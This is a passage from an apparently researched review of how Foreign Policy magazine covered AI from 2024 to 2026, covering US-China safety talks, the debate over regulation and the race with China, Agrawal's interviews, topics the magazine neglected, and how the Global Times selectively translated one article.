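The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, show why his aims are modest. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, but the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted relief from export controls, and the talks achieved little. One way around the deadlock would be "chips for safety", with Washington easing the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. But China could use the chips at once, while its promises would be hard to check.

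In a May commentary for Carnegie, Singer (2026) had already urged the two leaders to take up AI safety. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described how the two countries might cooperate without much trust. Each would get better at making its own systems safe, and they would keep enough contact to see roughly what the other was doing, without needing to adopt the same measures. This would lower the risk that an accident in one country harms the other, and might reduce some of the pressure to race.

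A week after Singer's article, Palmer (2026) argued in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* that the two leaders have fundamentally different ideas about the technology and how to regulate it. This would be a strong objection to a treaty, but it is weaker against Singer, who does not ask them to agree on first principles. It still raises the question of whether either leader would care enough to do the work.

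After the summit, Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). This is close to the limited cooperation Singer had in mind. Palmer was right that no common approach to regulation was in sight, and the new dialogue could fail, as the one in Geneva did.

At home, the argument is over whether regulation would help China catch up. In the autumn of 2026 the magazine ran "America Can Regulate AI—and Still Win the AI Race", a title that presents regulation as compatible with winning but still treats the race as the goal. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) had made a related case in July on the national security site Lawfare, arguing that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home without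 stifling competition, as China and European countries do.

Alvin Wang Graylin goes further than the magazine's headline. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the fear of losing to China by slowing down "complete BS". The best reply is Alperovitch's view of the stakes, but it depends on a lead in AI lasting. Chinese open-weight models caught up quickly, which suggests that such leads do not last long. It also suggests that American rules would have to cover foreign models used in the United States, because companies could otherwise avoid the rules by switching to those models.

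### Agrawal's own interviews and dispatches

The FP Live event most clearly about AI in this period was the 2025 session with Jared Cohen, "Safeguarding AI's Vulnerabilities". In its home-page announcement, Foreign Policy asked how to protect the AI economy while countries and companies raced to dominate it. The question takes the race for granted and concerns protecting the industry from its enemies rather than protecting the public from AI. It would suit Cohen, who works at a bank whose clients invest in the industry. The announcement does not name the interviewer, but it was probably Agrawal, the regular host. No 2026 FP Live episode devoted to AI has turned up.

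In an episode recorded in the summer of 2023, a listener asked Agrawal whether he thought generative AI and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) were a significant risk for democracies. Foreign Policy invited people to watch the video for his answer and did not print it.

Agrawal wrote to subscribers from the World Economic Forum in Davos and the Munich Security Conference in both 2025 and 2026. Personal Learnings describes these dispatches as mostly about Trump, Greenland and Europe's doubts about its American ally. Technology features more in the index's account of his May 2025 analysis of the fighting between India and Pakistan, in which he stressed the importance of drones and disinformation.

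### Subjects and countries with little coverage

Loss of control (the danger that people become unable to correct or stop a powerful AI system) and alignment (the research that tries to make such systems do what people intend) are hard to find in the magazine's work from these years. Singer's example in September 2026 was a model that helps terrorists. At the end of 2025, according to the index, Palmer predicted a major disaster in China from the misuse of AI, on the scale of the Wenzhou train crash or the Tianjin warehouse explosions. Both involve people misusing AI. Yet the July paper from the Carnegie Endowment, Singer's institution, says that even the leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Scharre had told the magazine's readers much the same in 2023.

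Perspectives from countries that mostly import AI are also scarce. In spring 2025 the home page carried the headline "Europe Must Avoid Becoming a Digital Colony", and Palmer reported regularly on Chinese companies and officials. But no article on AI by a writer based in India has turned up for 2024 to 2026, although the magazine devoted an issue to India. Much of the magazine is behind a paywall, so such articles may exist, but they were not prominent.

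### Who picked up the coverage

Within days of Palmer's September 2025 article, the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, published a shortened translation, Palmer's *美媒:美对华鹰派为何热衷谈AI* (2025). The title means roughly "US media: why America's China hawks love to talk about AI". The translation keeps his criticism of Washington and his praise for Chinese clean energy. It leaves out his account of how Xi's purge of a rival weakened China's fossil fuel lobby, and his remark that China threatens Taiwan's existence. The translator also added the word "American" to Palmer's claim that large language models are overhyped. The newspaper clearly found the article useful, but the edited translation is poor evidence of how Chinese readers would have judged the whole argument.

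There is less evidence of American readers' interest in the coverage. On two versions of the magazine's home page, from May 2024 and April 2025, none of the ten articles under "Subscribers' Picks" was about AI. The picks included articles on tariffs, the Middle East, and trophy cities in Egypt and Saudi Arabia. This is a tiny sample, and the magazine does not explain how it compiles the list. No government document citing the AI articles has turned up, nor has any study of how foreign affairs magazines write about AI.
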